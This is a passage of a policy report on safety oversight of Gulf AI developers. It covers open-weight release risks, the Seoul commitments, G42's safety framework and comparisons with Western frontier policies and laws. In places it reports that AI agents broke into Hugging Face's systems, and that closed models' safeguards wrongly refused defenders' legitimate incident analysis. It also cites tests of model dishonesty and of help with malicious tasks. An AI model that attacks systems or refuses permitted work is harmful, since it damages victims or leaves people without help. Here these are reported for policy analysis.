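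A model that ranks below other open models overall can still be the best for its size or at a particular skill. Small models can run on a laptop or phone, and in the Jais team's own tests the 3.7-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Jais 3 beat every open model of similar size on all ten agentic benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the smaller one solved 68% of the problems and its closest rival solved 44%. A scammer who wanted an Arabic-speaking agent on a cheap computer might therefore gain something from Jais 3 even though much stronger models exist. The danger is modest, but a developer shouldn't rely on a general ranking to decide whether releasing its model adds risk.

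The argument fails for the first open model to reach a dangerous level of capability. If only one downloadable model could walk an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the other open models would be no substitute for it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues that some future models could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of publishing them.

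The effect of such a release depends mostly on how much earlier it makes the capability public. If a Gulf developer matched the frontier and published its model immediately, everyone would get that level of capability four to seven months early, judging by the recent lag of open-weight models. Without the release, software companies could use those months to fix flaws that the new models can find. The delay would help less against biological attacks, because preparing for them takes years.

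The gap could also become much longer if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, whether for commercial reasons or because Beijing told them to. A Gulf release could then be the only open model at its level for years. A developer that defends its releases by pointing to Chinese models would need to check before each release that equally strong Chinese models are still available. There is also a risk that every developer justifies its releases by pointing to the others, so that the capabilities of downloadable models keep rising without anyone deciding that they should.

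Publishing a model's data, code and training methods would help other well-funded developers build the next one, whereas the weights alone give users a model of fixed ability. The material published for K2 Horizon contains little that the leading laboratories don't know. But a frontier developer as open as MBZUAI is today would give its rivals, including Chinese ones, methods that the other leading companies keep secret.

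### Open models for defence

G42 publicly supports open models. On 27 July 2026 it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, an Nvidia-led group that promotes open models and tools for cybersecurity. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "an essential part" of AI's future "alongside frontier closed models", according to The National's *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (2026).

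In the alliance's main example, from that same month, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models. Hugging Face first tried to trace the attack with closed commercial models, but their safeguards wrongly blocked the requests as hacking, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and contain the intrusion.

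The episode is good evidence that defenders need models they control, but weaker evidence for publishing frontier models, because GLM-5.2 was sufficient despite being months behind the best closed models. Closed developers could also solve part of the problem by giving trusted security teams a version with fewer restrictions, though a company under attack might not want to wait for approval or send its private data to a supplier.

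NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* accepts that people can misuse open models or remove their safeguards. It answers that closed models carry similar risks and that secrecy doesn't stop determined attackers. That is true of a government spy agency that can steal weights or trick a closed model, but an amateur can download a model much more easily than steal one. The founding statement recommends "strong safeguards" and "rigorous evaluation" but doesn't set a capability level at which members should keep a model closed.

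The list of partners has more than a hundred organisations, including Microsoft and Humain's partners Mistral, Cohere and Reflection AI, but not Humain, TII or MBZUAI. Engadget notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were also missing at the launch. However, all but Anthropic signed a separate letter supporting open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

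Many members benefit commercially when good models are free. Nvidia sells chips for running them, and G42 rents out computers that can do so. G42 also gave up little by joining, because the founding statement doesn't oblige members to publish any model. G42's safety framework has its own rule on which of its models may be open.

### Would a successful developer stay open?

Developers outside the Gulf seem to become less open as their models improve. Meta was the best-known defender of open weights while it published Llama, but it did not release the weights of Muse Spark, the model that brought it back near the frontier. It later published the weights of a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer. OpenAI has similarly published gpt-oss while keeping its stronger models closed, and Alibaba publishes many Qwen models while keeping some of the largest closed. SpaceXAI may be an exception, since NVIDIA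 says it plans to publish the weights of its Grok models. However, it published Grok 2.5 only in August 2025, when Grok 4 was already out.

Developers decide whether to publish their weights mostly for commercial reasons. A developer in second or third place loses few paying customers by publishing and gains attention. A leading developer can charge high prices for its best model, and it would lose much of that income if any cloud company could offer the same model.

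MBZUAI is under less pressure than Meta because a university doesn't have to earn its money back, and its models now stand out mainly for their openness. But to reach the frontier, it would need far more computing power than it has used so far, most likely on G42's machines. If G42 gave up hundreds of millions of dollars in rent for a single training run, it would expect a say in what happened to the model. Abu Dhabi's leaders might also prefer to keep the model private as a strategic advantage, especially if it were good at cyberattacks.

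Washington might also object. If G42 or MBZUAI trained a frontier model on American chips and published its weights, Chinese developers could download the model without needing access to the chips. Publication would probably be legal, but the Commerce Department could hold it against G42 when the company's exemption next came up for renewal.

American officials might also welcome such a model. Engadget cites reports that the Trump administration was considering a broad ban on Chinese open models, which have become popular because they are cheap. American companies that used them would need a replacement, and an Emirati model trained on American chips might be acceptable. The administration would have to weigh the benefit to American users against how much the model would help Chinese developers. It would probably worry less about a model slightly behind the frontier than about one that led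 it.

A Gulf developer that reached the frontier would therefore probably keep its best model closed and publish smaller or older ones. If it delayed releasing its best model until another open model was equally capable, it would lose the prestige of being first, but the release would add little to what attackers could already download.

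## What did they promise at Seoul, and what does G42's safety framework say?

G42 and TII promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 not to develop or deploy a frontier model if they couldn't keep its risks within limits set in advance. MBZUAI and Humain have not signed that promise. In February 2025 G42 published a safety framework that sets out which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it would do if it found them. TII has apparently never published one. G42's framework includes conditions for halting a model's development, but G42's own managers would decide whether a model met them. There is also no public sign of the annual outside reviews the company promised.

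### What the Seoul commitments require

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, with 16 companies as the first signatories. The full text is available in an online archive of AI policy documents, as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and check how close its models are
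- decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model at all
- publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025
- be open about how it carries out these promises, except where this would increase the risk or reveal too much commercial information

The commitments are voluntary, and each company judges its own models. It must explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess the risks, so a company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so. If it withholds details from the public, it should still share them with trusted bodies, such as its home government. For G42 and TII, that is the government of the UAE. The country's national security adviser chairs G42, and authorities in Abu Dhabi own TII.

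The commitments apply only to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. No Gulf developer has trained such a model since the summit, so most of the commitments have not yet applied to G42 or TII.

This limit rises as the most advanced models improve. K2 Horizon is almost certainly more capable than any model that existed in May 2024, but it doesn't count as frontier AI today, so the commitments wouldn't cover it even if MBZUAI had signed. A model could therefore become dangerous without the commitments ever applying to it, as long as other models were more capable.

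Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) had joined by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. As of June 2026, the UK government had last added signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three months before Humain was founded.

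Humain is indirectly connected to the Seoul commitments through MiniMax, which signed them and built the model behind humain-m3. But MiniMax had not published a safety framework by December 2025, so Humain's customers can learn little from its signature about how MiniMax would handle a dangerous model.

### What is in G42's framework?

G42 (2025) published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. G42 developed it with help from METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

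The framework is built around two capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which G42 must strengthen its safeguards. One covers biological threats and the other covers offensive cybersecurity (using a model to attack computer systems). G42's online summary lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions".

G42's press release and its later transparency report say that the framework's thresholds also cover "autonomous decision-making risks". METR lists only biological and cyber threats for G42, so the company seems to have advertised a threshold that it had not yet set. The lack of an autonomy threshold matters more now than it did in early 2025, because the newest models from MBZUAI and G42 are designed for agentic work. The framework also has no threshold for chemical weapons, which Meta, Amazon and others cover.

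G42 has four levels of safeguards against misuse by a model's users and four against theft of its weights:

| Level | Deployment safeguards | Security safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards for minimal risks | Basic, with open release possible |
| 2 | Live monitoring, filtering of prompts, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks |
| 3 | Red-teaming, adversarial testing, gradual release | Encryption, access that needs more than one person, checks on every request |
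| 4 | Maximum safety protocols | Maximum security |

Red-teaming means having testers act as attackers. The summary gives no details of the fourth level in either column, so it is hard to tell what G42 would add for its most dangerous models.

The security levels also limit which models G42 can publish. The framework mentions open release only at level 1, for models with "no significant security risks". A model that needed level 2 would have to stay on G42's own or its customers' machines, because access controls are useless once anyone can download the weights. G42 could therefore publish a frontier model only if it had good reason to think the model was little help in making biological weapons or breaking into computers. This may conflict with the support for frontier open models that G42 expressed when it joined Nvidia's alliance.

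G42 put a Frontier AI Governance Board in charge of compliance and incidents. The press release names four people, all from G42's own management:

- Andrew Jackson, chief responsible AI officer, who led the board
- Alexander Trafton, head of technology risk
- Martin Edelman, general counsel
- Adele O'Herlihy, head of responsible AI

Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, so he led both the team that would build any dangerous model and the board that would decide how to respond. By February 2026 he had become G42's group chief AI officer, according to G42 (2026).

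G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases. The first six months were for governance, basic security and "capability definitions", and the next six were for monitoring and red-teaming. After a year, the company would move on to continuous improvement and more work with outside organisations. The definitions of dangerous capabilities apparently still needed work when the framework came out, since they were a task for the first phase.

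### A dangerous model, step by step

Suppose that Inception trains a large model on G42's new chips, and that the model can guide someone with little laboratory experience through making a dangerous virus. The framework and the approval process described in G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) suggest that events would go roughly as follows:

1. **Before training**, Inception's staff assess the project's risks. They send the assessment to the Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee, which appears to be the governance board under a new name. If the committee finds the risk too high and the staff can't reduce it, the project doesn't go ahead. But nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do, so the committee can judge only the plan.
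2. **During and after training**, G42 tests the model. METR credits the framework with rules on when to test and with an intention to bring out a model's full abilities, so refusal tests alone would not be enough.
3. **When the results come in**, G42 decides whether the model has crossed the biological threshold. METR quotes the threshold as the point where a model's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats". A university textbook could arguably do that too, so G42 would have to decide how much extra help is too much.
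4. **If the model has crossed the threshold**, G42 applies the deployment and security levels that go with it. Level 2 or above would mean filtering users' questions, monitoring their conversations and keeping the weights private. The press release also mentions changing the model's behaviour or limiting its deployment.
5. **Before release**, G42 checks whether the safeguards work. If testers can still get instructions for the virus, G42 should hold the model back. METR counts G42 among the eight developers, out of 12, that set conditions for halting deployment, and among the seven that do so for halting development.
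6. **For the final decision**, both the frontier committee and a general review committee have to approve the model.
7. **After release**, G42 should tell the public how it handled the risk, most likely in its next annual transparency report. That could be months later, and G42 could reasonably leave out anything that would help an attacker.

G42 has the most freedom in judging whether the model's help is serious enough to cross the threshold and, later, whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's policy, as METR quotes it, gives more specific guidance on the first judgement. Its assessors compare what people with a basic science education could do using the model with what they could do using 2023-level online resources, given funding and up to a year. Two teams of experts could still disagree about the result.

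The second decision is just as difficult. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous questions might be enough against casual users but not against someone who can try a thousand times. G42 would also make the decision after an expensive training run, so its managers would have a strong reason to find the filter adequate.

It isn't entirely clear who at G42 has final authority. The transparency report requires both committees to approve a model before it goes live, but it also makes a separate Responsible AI team responsible for "signing off on projects". The general review committee can halt a project "in extreme cases". An executive council above them all sets G42's policy on responsible AI and gets its authority from the chief executive. If the frontier committee refused to approve an important model, the council or the chief executive could presumably overrule it.

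G42's general Responsible AI Policy may offer another way around a refusal. Business leaders can ask in advance for permission to depart from the policy, sometimes for a limited period. G42 doesn't say whether they could use this procedure to avoid the safeguards on a frontier model. Every large company needs some procedure for exceptions, but G42 could easily rule out using it for a model that has crossed a threshold.

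Such vagueness is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks, including G42's, against 65 criteria based partly on practice in aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, and often didn't make clear who could veto a model. Only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, so Jackson's position evidently didn't qualify. Stelling and her colleagues worked at SaferAI, which had advised G42, so they are not fully independent judges of its framework.

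### Would MBZUAI's models be covered?

The framework should cover Inception's models, even though Inception is a separate company within the group. In Cabral (2025), *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*, G42 describes standards that apply across its "operational domains". G42 also keeps an internal register of every model it is developing, starting at the design stage.

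Models that G42 develops with partners are a harder case. Inception42 helped to build Jais 3, so G42 would probably have to treat the model as one of its own. K2 Horizon belongs to MBZUAI, a separate institution that has not signed the Seoul commitments. MBZUAI works with G42 and Microsoft on the Responsible AI Future Foundation, which funds and carries out research but doesn't approve models.

If G42 wanted to use K2 Horizon in its own products, it would have to put the model through its procurement checks, which consist of more than 40 questions on subjects such as legal compliance, training data, privacy and tests for bias. A review committee can reject a model if the risks are too high or if G42 can't find out enough about them. G42 doesn't mention biological or cyber capabilities among the subjects, so a supplier could perhaps answer all the questions without having tested a model for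 either.

G42 has more influence over MBZUAI as a supplier of computing power. If MBZUAI trained a frontier model on Core42's machines, it would be a cloud customer. G42 doesn't appear to make its cloud customers follow the framework, but it could start. It already uses "flow-down requirements" to pass some obligations on to organisations that take its models, such as telling users they are talking to an AI. A similar clause in a contract for tens of thousands of chips could require MBZUAI to test for the same dangers as Inception does and to stop at the same thresholds.

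Without such a clause, the Gulf's first frontier model could fall outside both the framework and the Seoul commitments. MBZUAI trained the Gulf's largest recent models, so it is at least as likely as Inception to build that model.

### What has G42 delivered?

G42 has published the documents it promised, but there is little public evidence of what it does with them. The table shows the record up to mid-November 2026.

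| Promise | Public record |
|---|---|
| Safety framework by February 2025 | Published on 6 February 2025 |
| Governance board | Named in February 2025, apparently renamed by October |
| Annual transparency report | One, from October 2025 |
| Annual outside review | None found |
| Continuous refinement of the framework | No new version found |
| X-Risks Leaderboard | Launched in February 2025, no current results found |

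The transparency report describes how G42 organises its work, including an anonymous hotline run by an outside company, and says 92% of full-time staff have completed basic training on AI and its risks. But it gives no results from biological or cyber tests and doesn't say whether any G42 model has come close to a threshold. The register of models was "newly established", and the executive council was "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had not yet done much. This was eight months after G42 published the framework, though it had planned to set up the framework's governance within six.

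A second report would have been due around October 2026. None seems to have appeared, though a delay of a few weeks would mean little.

The missing outside reviews are more serious. In the report, G42 writes that it "will conduct" annual external audits, so by October 2025 it had probably not had one. In February 2026, a year after the framework came out, G42 listed its responsible AI achievements in an announcement with Credo AI, an American company that sells software for managing AI risks. The list includes the framework, the transparency report and a "Responsible AI Compendium", but no outside review. G42 may have had a review done privately, in which case it could publish the reviewer's name and main conclusions without revealing anything dangerous.

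Stelling and colleagues scored G42's written framework but did not inspect its work, so their assessment can't show what the company does in practice. They warn that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents suggest. An auditor inside G42 could check, for instance, whether the frontier committee had ever asked a team to change a model.

The framework has probably not changed since 2025. In May 2026 G42 was still offering it for download, with no sign of a new version. Several other developers had revised theirs by then, though Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments. G42 has an obvious reason to revise its framework, because G42 left autonomous operation and manipulation for later.

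G42 launched the X-Risks Leaderboard with the framework, as an open platform for measuring how much AI models could help with dangerous work in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It was a good idea, because outsiders could have used it to compare Jais with other models, and it covered chemistry, which the framework's thresholds do not. But no current results are easy to find. The transparency report's section on G42's part in evaluating AI describes one leaderboard for Arabic and another for medical models, but doesn't mention this one. G42 may have dropped the project or moved it inside the company. That could be justified, since detailed results might show attackers which models to use.

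In G42's defence, its own models are well below the frontier and probably can't do much of what the framework is meant to guard against. Detailed tests of a 7-billion-parameter Arabic model might waste specialists' time. But G42 could publish a paragraph for each new model stating which tests it ran and why the model is below both thresholds. This would take little work and give its staff practice before they have to assess a model that might reach a threshold.

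### TII's missing framework

TII made the same promise in Seoul and missed the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a copy from December 2025, lists TII among six signatories that had not published a framework, along with MiniMax, Mistral, Inflection AI, 01.AI and Zhipu AI (the company behind the GLM models). An earlier copy also listed Nvidia, which has since published one. In June 2026, a newer edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still covered the same 12 developers. METR doesn't seem to update these pages often, so they could be missing a recent TII framework, but there is no sign that TII has published one.

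TII doesn't appear to have explained publicly why it hasn't published a framework. It could argue that it doesn't need one, because the commitments concern frontier models and it has concentrated on small models since Falcon 180B. But the promise to publish had a fixed date, and several signatories without a frontier model, including G42 and Cohere, met it.

A framework is also most useful before a developer reaches the frontier, because a team that has spent months training an expensive model will find it harder to agree on a threshold that might stop its release. TII could draw on METR's example framework for "pre-frontier" AI, and METR offers to help developers write their own. TII could begin with a page or two naming the test scores or the amount of training compute at which it would start looking for dangerous capabilities.

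The gap would matter a great deal if Abu Dhabi gave TII a large share of G42's chips for a national training run. TII's researchers would then be bound by the Seoul commitments as soon as their model matched the best in the world, but they would have no written rules for keeping them. TII could fix this most quickly by adopting G42's framework, although it would need its own committee to apply it.

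## How does their oversight compare with that of Western developers?

Stelling and colleagues ranked G42's safety framework third of twelve, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's but ahead of Google DeepMind's. But in practice, the Gulf companies are far behind all three. The Western developers publish the results of dangerous-capability tests on their main models and let outsiders test some of them, while no such results are public for any model from G42, TII or Humain.

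The law also treats Gulf and Western developers differently for now. California and the European Union (EU) can fine the largest developers for breaking rules on severe risks. Those rules would apply to a Gulf developer that trained a frontier model and offered it in those places, but today's Gulf models are too small to be covered.

### The developers side by side

The table shows the public record as of mid-November 2026 and includes xAI as a weaker Western case. The thresholds come from METR's December 2025 comparison, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

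| Developer | Safety framework | Thresholds cover | Dangerous-capability results | Tests by outsiders | Serious incidents | Frontier laws with fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, AI research | For major models | Yes, including government institutes | Must report | Apply |
| OpenAI | Yes | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | For major models | Yes, including government institutes | Must report | Apply |
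| Google DeepMind | Yes | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | For major models | Yes, including government institutes | Must report | Apply |
| xAI | Yes | CBRN and cyber weapons, loss of control | Irregular | Some | Must report | Apply |
| G42 | Yes | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | None found | None found | Internal procedure | Not at present |
| TII | None found | – | None found | None found | None found | Not at present |
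| Humain | None found | – | None found | None found | None found | Not at present |
| MBZUAI | None found | – | Refusal tests only | None found | None found | Not at present |

TII's closest Western counterpart is Mistral, which also signed the Seoul commitments and missed the deadline for a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their practices as well as their documents, ranks Mistral last and gives it a failing grade, along with xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Western developers therefore don't always have good oversight, but Mistral has at least signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework for any model large enough to fall under the rules on severe risks.

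### Why did G42's framework score so well?

Stelling and colleagues gave each framework a mark in four areas and weighted them equally:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 22% | 22% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 27% | 5% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 11% | 16% |
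| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 20% | 16% |

G42 scores higher than Google DeepMind only on governance. Without that area, Google DeepMind would average 23% and G42 20%. G42 earned its high governance score by naming a board responsible for dangerous models and promising internal audits and yearly external ones. But there is no public sign that an external audit has taken place, so outsiders can't confirm that G42 has kept a promise on which its highest score depends. The graders' ties to G42 are another reason for caution.

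G42 also does well in other comparisons of the frameworks' text. METR looks for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. It finds all nine in the frameworks of G42, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but only six in xAI's.

G42's biological threshold is also closer to Western practice than it appears in the short version. In a longer passage that METR quotes, G42 worries about a model that helps someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon. OpenAI has a similar test for novices, but it specifies that the model's help must be meaningful compared with the tools available in 2021, while G42 gives no baseline.

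A precise safety threshold can still be a bad one. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's framework in late 2025 required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders can run MASK, but xAI measures the answer rate on restricted questions with an internal test. That test shows only whether the model refuses, so a very dangerous model could pass it as long as nobody found a way around the refusals.

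Grades for practice cover fewer companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) assessed eight, none of them from the Gulf, and gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. Nobody seems to have published a comparable grade for G42, so its third place is evidence only that its document is fairly good.

### Can outsiders see the framework in use?

When Western developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which reports how they tested the model and what they found. Anthropic, for example, ran trials to see whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with biological weapons and tested whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen. OpenAI reported that before it added safeguards, its research agent was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. METR cites both cases. These published findings give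 readers a basis for disputing a company's conclusions.

G42 has published nothing comparable for Jais. In October 2025, according to its transparency report, the company was still adding information on responsible AI to its model cards, the shorter technical descriptions that come with a model. G42 can tell the public very little without breaking its framework, because the framework lacks commitments to share test results, a gap that Stelling and colleagues list among its weaknesses.

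G42 does have some means of testing. Aletihad reported at the launch of the company's X-Risks Leaderboard that it was built on a "Safety Evaluation Suite" at Inception. G42's workflow also calls for independent teams to test high-risk and frontier models before the committees approve them. It isn't clear whether those teams would come from outside the company.

In late 2024 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes published the results of their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia was among the ten founding members of the international network of such institutes that November. G42 writes that oversight of AI in the UAE "lies with the UAE Ministry of AI", but it mentions no government tests of its models.

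Open weights partly make up for this. CAISI, the American institute, has tested downloadable Chinese models, and it could do the same with Falcon or K2 Horizon without permission from their developers in Abu Dhabi. Outside researchers could also train such a model to be as dangerous as possible and publish the results. They couldn't do this with a closed frontier model from G42 unless the company gave them access.

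The US government may learn much more about G42's chips than about its models. G42 describes staff screening, continuous monitoring and logs for the clusters that hold American chips, in addition to its planned tracking system. These records could show how much computation a training run used, which matters because that number determines which models several laws cover. They would not show whether the finished model could help someone make a virus.

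In fairness to the Gulf developers, a weak model needs less testing. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* recommends low-cost evaluations for a developer whose models are well behind the most capable or hazardous ones, and more thorough tests once it catches up.

MBZUAI's models are harder to judge because its flagship, K2 Horizon, is a capable agent that helped with 42% of the malicious tasks in the university's own tests. MBZUAI published those results although it had made no promise at Seoul, which puts it ahead of both Gulf signatories on this point. The obvious next step would be an inexpensive test of how much the model could help an attacker in practice.

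### Which foreign laws would reach a Gulf developer?

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Posting weights online where Europeans can download them counts as offering the model. American state laws apply to much larger models and mostly to companies with high revenue.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Main duties | Maximum fine |
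|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic rules | About 10^23 FLOP | None | Copyright policy, summary of training data, technical documents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP | None | Also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights | Same |
| California | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million a year for the full duties | Publish a framework and follow it, report on new models and serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
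| New York, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million a year | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's basic rules already cover K2 Horizon, whose flagship took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The rules require open-source models to have a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but exempt them from most of the paperwork. MBZUAI has published far more than a summary, so it should have little trouble complying.

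The severe-risk rules start at a level no Gulf developer has reached. K2-V2, the largest Gulf training run so far, took about half of 10^25 FLOP. But a frontier attempt would cross the line almost at once. At 35% utilisation, the 35,000 GB300s that G42 or Humain may buy under its 2025 approval could perform:

89,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 3.1 × 10^19 operations a second

At that rate, they would pass the EU's threshold in less than four days and California's in about 37. Publishing the weights would not free them from the severe-risk duties, because the exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those.

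Humain's position in Europe is more complicated, because MiniMax built humain-m3. Under the Act, a company is a model's provider if it has the model developed for it and offers it under its own name, which fits Humain. But under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies an existing model normally becomes a provider only if the new training takes more than a third of the original compute. The Arabic training took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, almost certainly less than a third of what MiniMax M3 took. Humain would have to settle whether it counts as the provider before selling the model in Europe.

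#### The EU's code of practice

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signing is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign has to satisfy the European Commission in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere signed in 2025, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. No Gulf developer was on the Commission's list of signatories that August.

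G42 would have to rewrite its framework to follow the code. The code covers four dangers: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Of these, G42 has thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons. As METR points out, the code also calls for measurable thresholds, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

One such document is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both the EU code and California's law and keeps separate from its older voluntary framework. It covers all four dangers, though it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also describes how staff investigate an incident and decide whether the company must report it to the authorities.

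G42 says its practices align with European law, and its basic staff training covers the AI Act. But it describes aligning only with the Act's risk categories for particular uses, such as hiring and law enforcement. The Act's rules for general-purpose models are separate.

#### California, New York and Illinois

California's law would be the hardest for MBZUAI to avoid, since the university runs a laboratory in Sunnyvale. If researchers there helped to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, MBZUAI would have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in immediate danger. It would escape the fines and the duty to publish a safety framework if it earned no more than $500 million a year, which might be the case for a university. But the law counts the revenue of affiliates under common control, and nobody has tested whether that would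 include other bodies owned by Abu Dhabi. G42 and Humain would find it much harder to argue that they are too small.

New York's law covers models a developer trains, offers or runs at least partly in the state. Core42 has computing capacity there, so a Gulf developer that trained a frontier model on it could fall under the law even without customers in New York. The version the legislature passed in 2025 exempted accredited universities doing academic research, and MBZUAI might try to use that exemption. Illinois has its own law, and a developer with business there would need to check whether it met that law's definitions.

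Training a model on American chips is not enough to bring a company under any of these laws. A developer that kept its frontier model in the Gulf and sold it only to governments in the Middle East and Africa could avoid them all. That is a realistic plan for G42, which already sells "sovereign AI" to such governments, but it would mean giving up the richest markets.

The fines also vary in how much they would hurt a company. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million. California's $1 million fine is small compared with the roughly $385 million in rent that G42 would lose by using 35,000 GB300s for one 90-day training run. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework. A cautious company could respond by making its promises vaguer.

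### How firm is Western oversight?

Western oversight was also mostly voluntary until recently. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until that August. Before then, a company that broke its own framework mainly risked damage to its reputation.

Several companies loosened their promises when keeping them became inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic relaxed its standard for protecting model weights against insiders one week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model that needed to meet it. OpenAI dropped safety drills and added a clause that lets it take competitors' behaviour into account. Google DeepMind replaced a fixed schedule of evaluations with "regular" ones.

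xAI went further. The draft of its framework contained specific thresholds for cyberattacks, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them. The final version, published the next month, left them out. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to share test results.

The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). G42's framework still has conditions for halting development, so on this point it is now stricter on paper than the policy of Anthropic, the developer with the highest score. But G42 has never had to apply those conditions, and a Gulf developer that came close to the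 frontier would face the same competitive pressure under which Anthropic changed its policy.

Publishing test results doesn't make a company's models safe, either. OpenAI had one of the best frameworks on paper when agents running on its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Even frontier developers rarely report how their models do on responsible-AI benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which also finds that transparency about large models declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

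In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. G42 had promised yearly external audits more than a year and a half earlier. The accord alone is no better than that promise, but the American companies will have gone further than G42 if they publish what their auditors find.

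Anthropic made a more demanding commitment that month when it agreed to accept embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work within the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that other developers do the same, but Anthropic committed without waiting for them. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). An embedded evaluator could see a problem during training, while the company still had time to act, instead of reading about it in a system card.

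Before it trains any dangerous models, G42 could invite an outside organisation to check whether it follows its safety framework. METR and SaferAI already know the framework, but they helped to write it, so an organisation that had no part in it would be a more convincing judge.

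## Who outside the state could hold a state-linked developer to its word?

The US government has more power over G42 and Humain than any other outsider, because it can cut off their chips. So far it has used that power mainly to keep American technology away from China, and it has not publicly asked either company to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Within the UAE and Saudi Arabia, employees, journalists and judges have little freedom to challenge a state-owned company.

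### How outsiders enforce a promise

A company can be held to a promise only if someone outside it finds out that the promise was broken and someone, often a different person, can impose consequences. For example, an engineer might tell a reporter that her team skipped a safety test. After the story runs, legislators might question the chief executive, investors might ask what the lapse will cost them, and a rival might win over some worried customers.

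Courts can protect the engineer's job and the newspaper's right to publish, and they can order the company to hand over documents. Rivals and academics can check a company's public claims, as researchers at ETH Zurich did with K2 Think, but they can't check a test that the company keeps private.

### The Hugging Face incident

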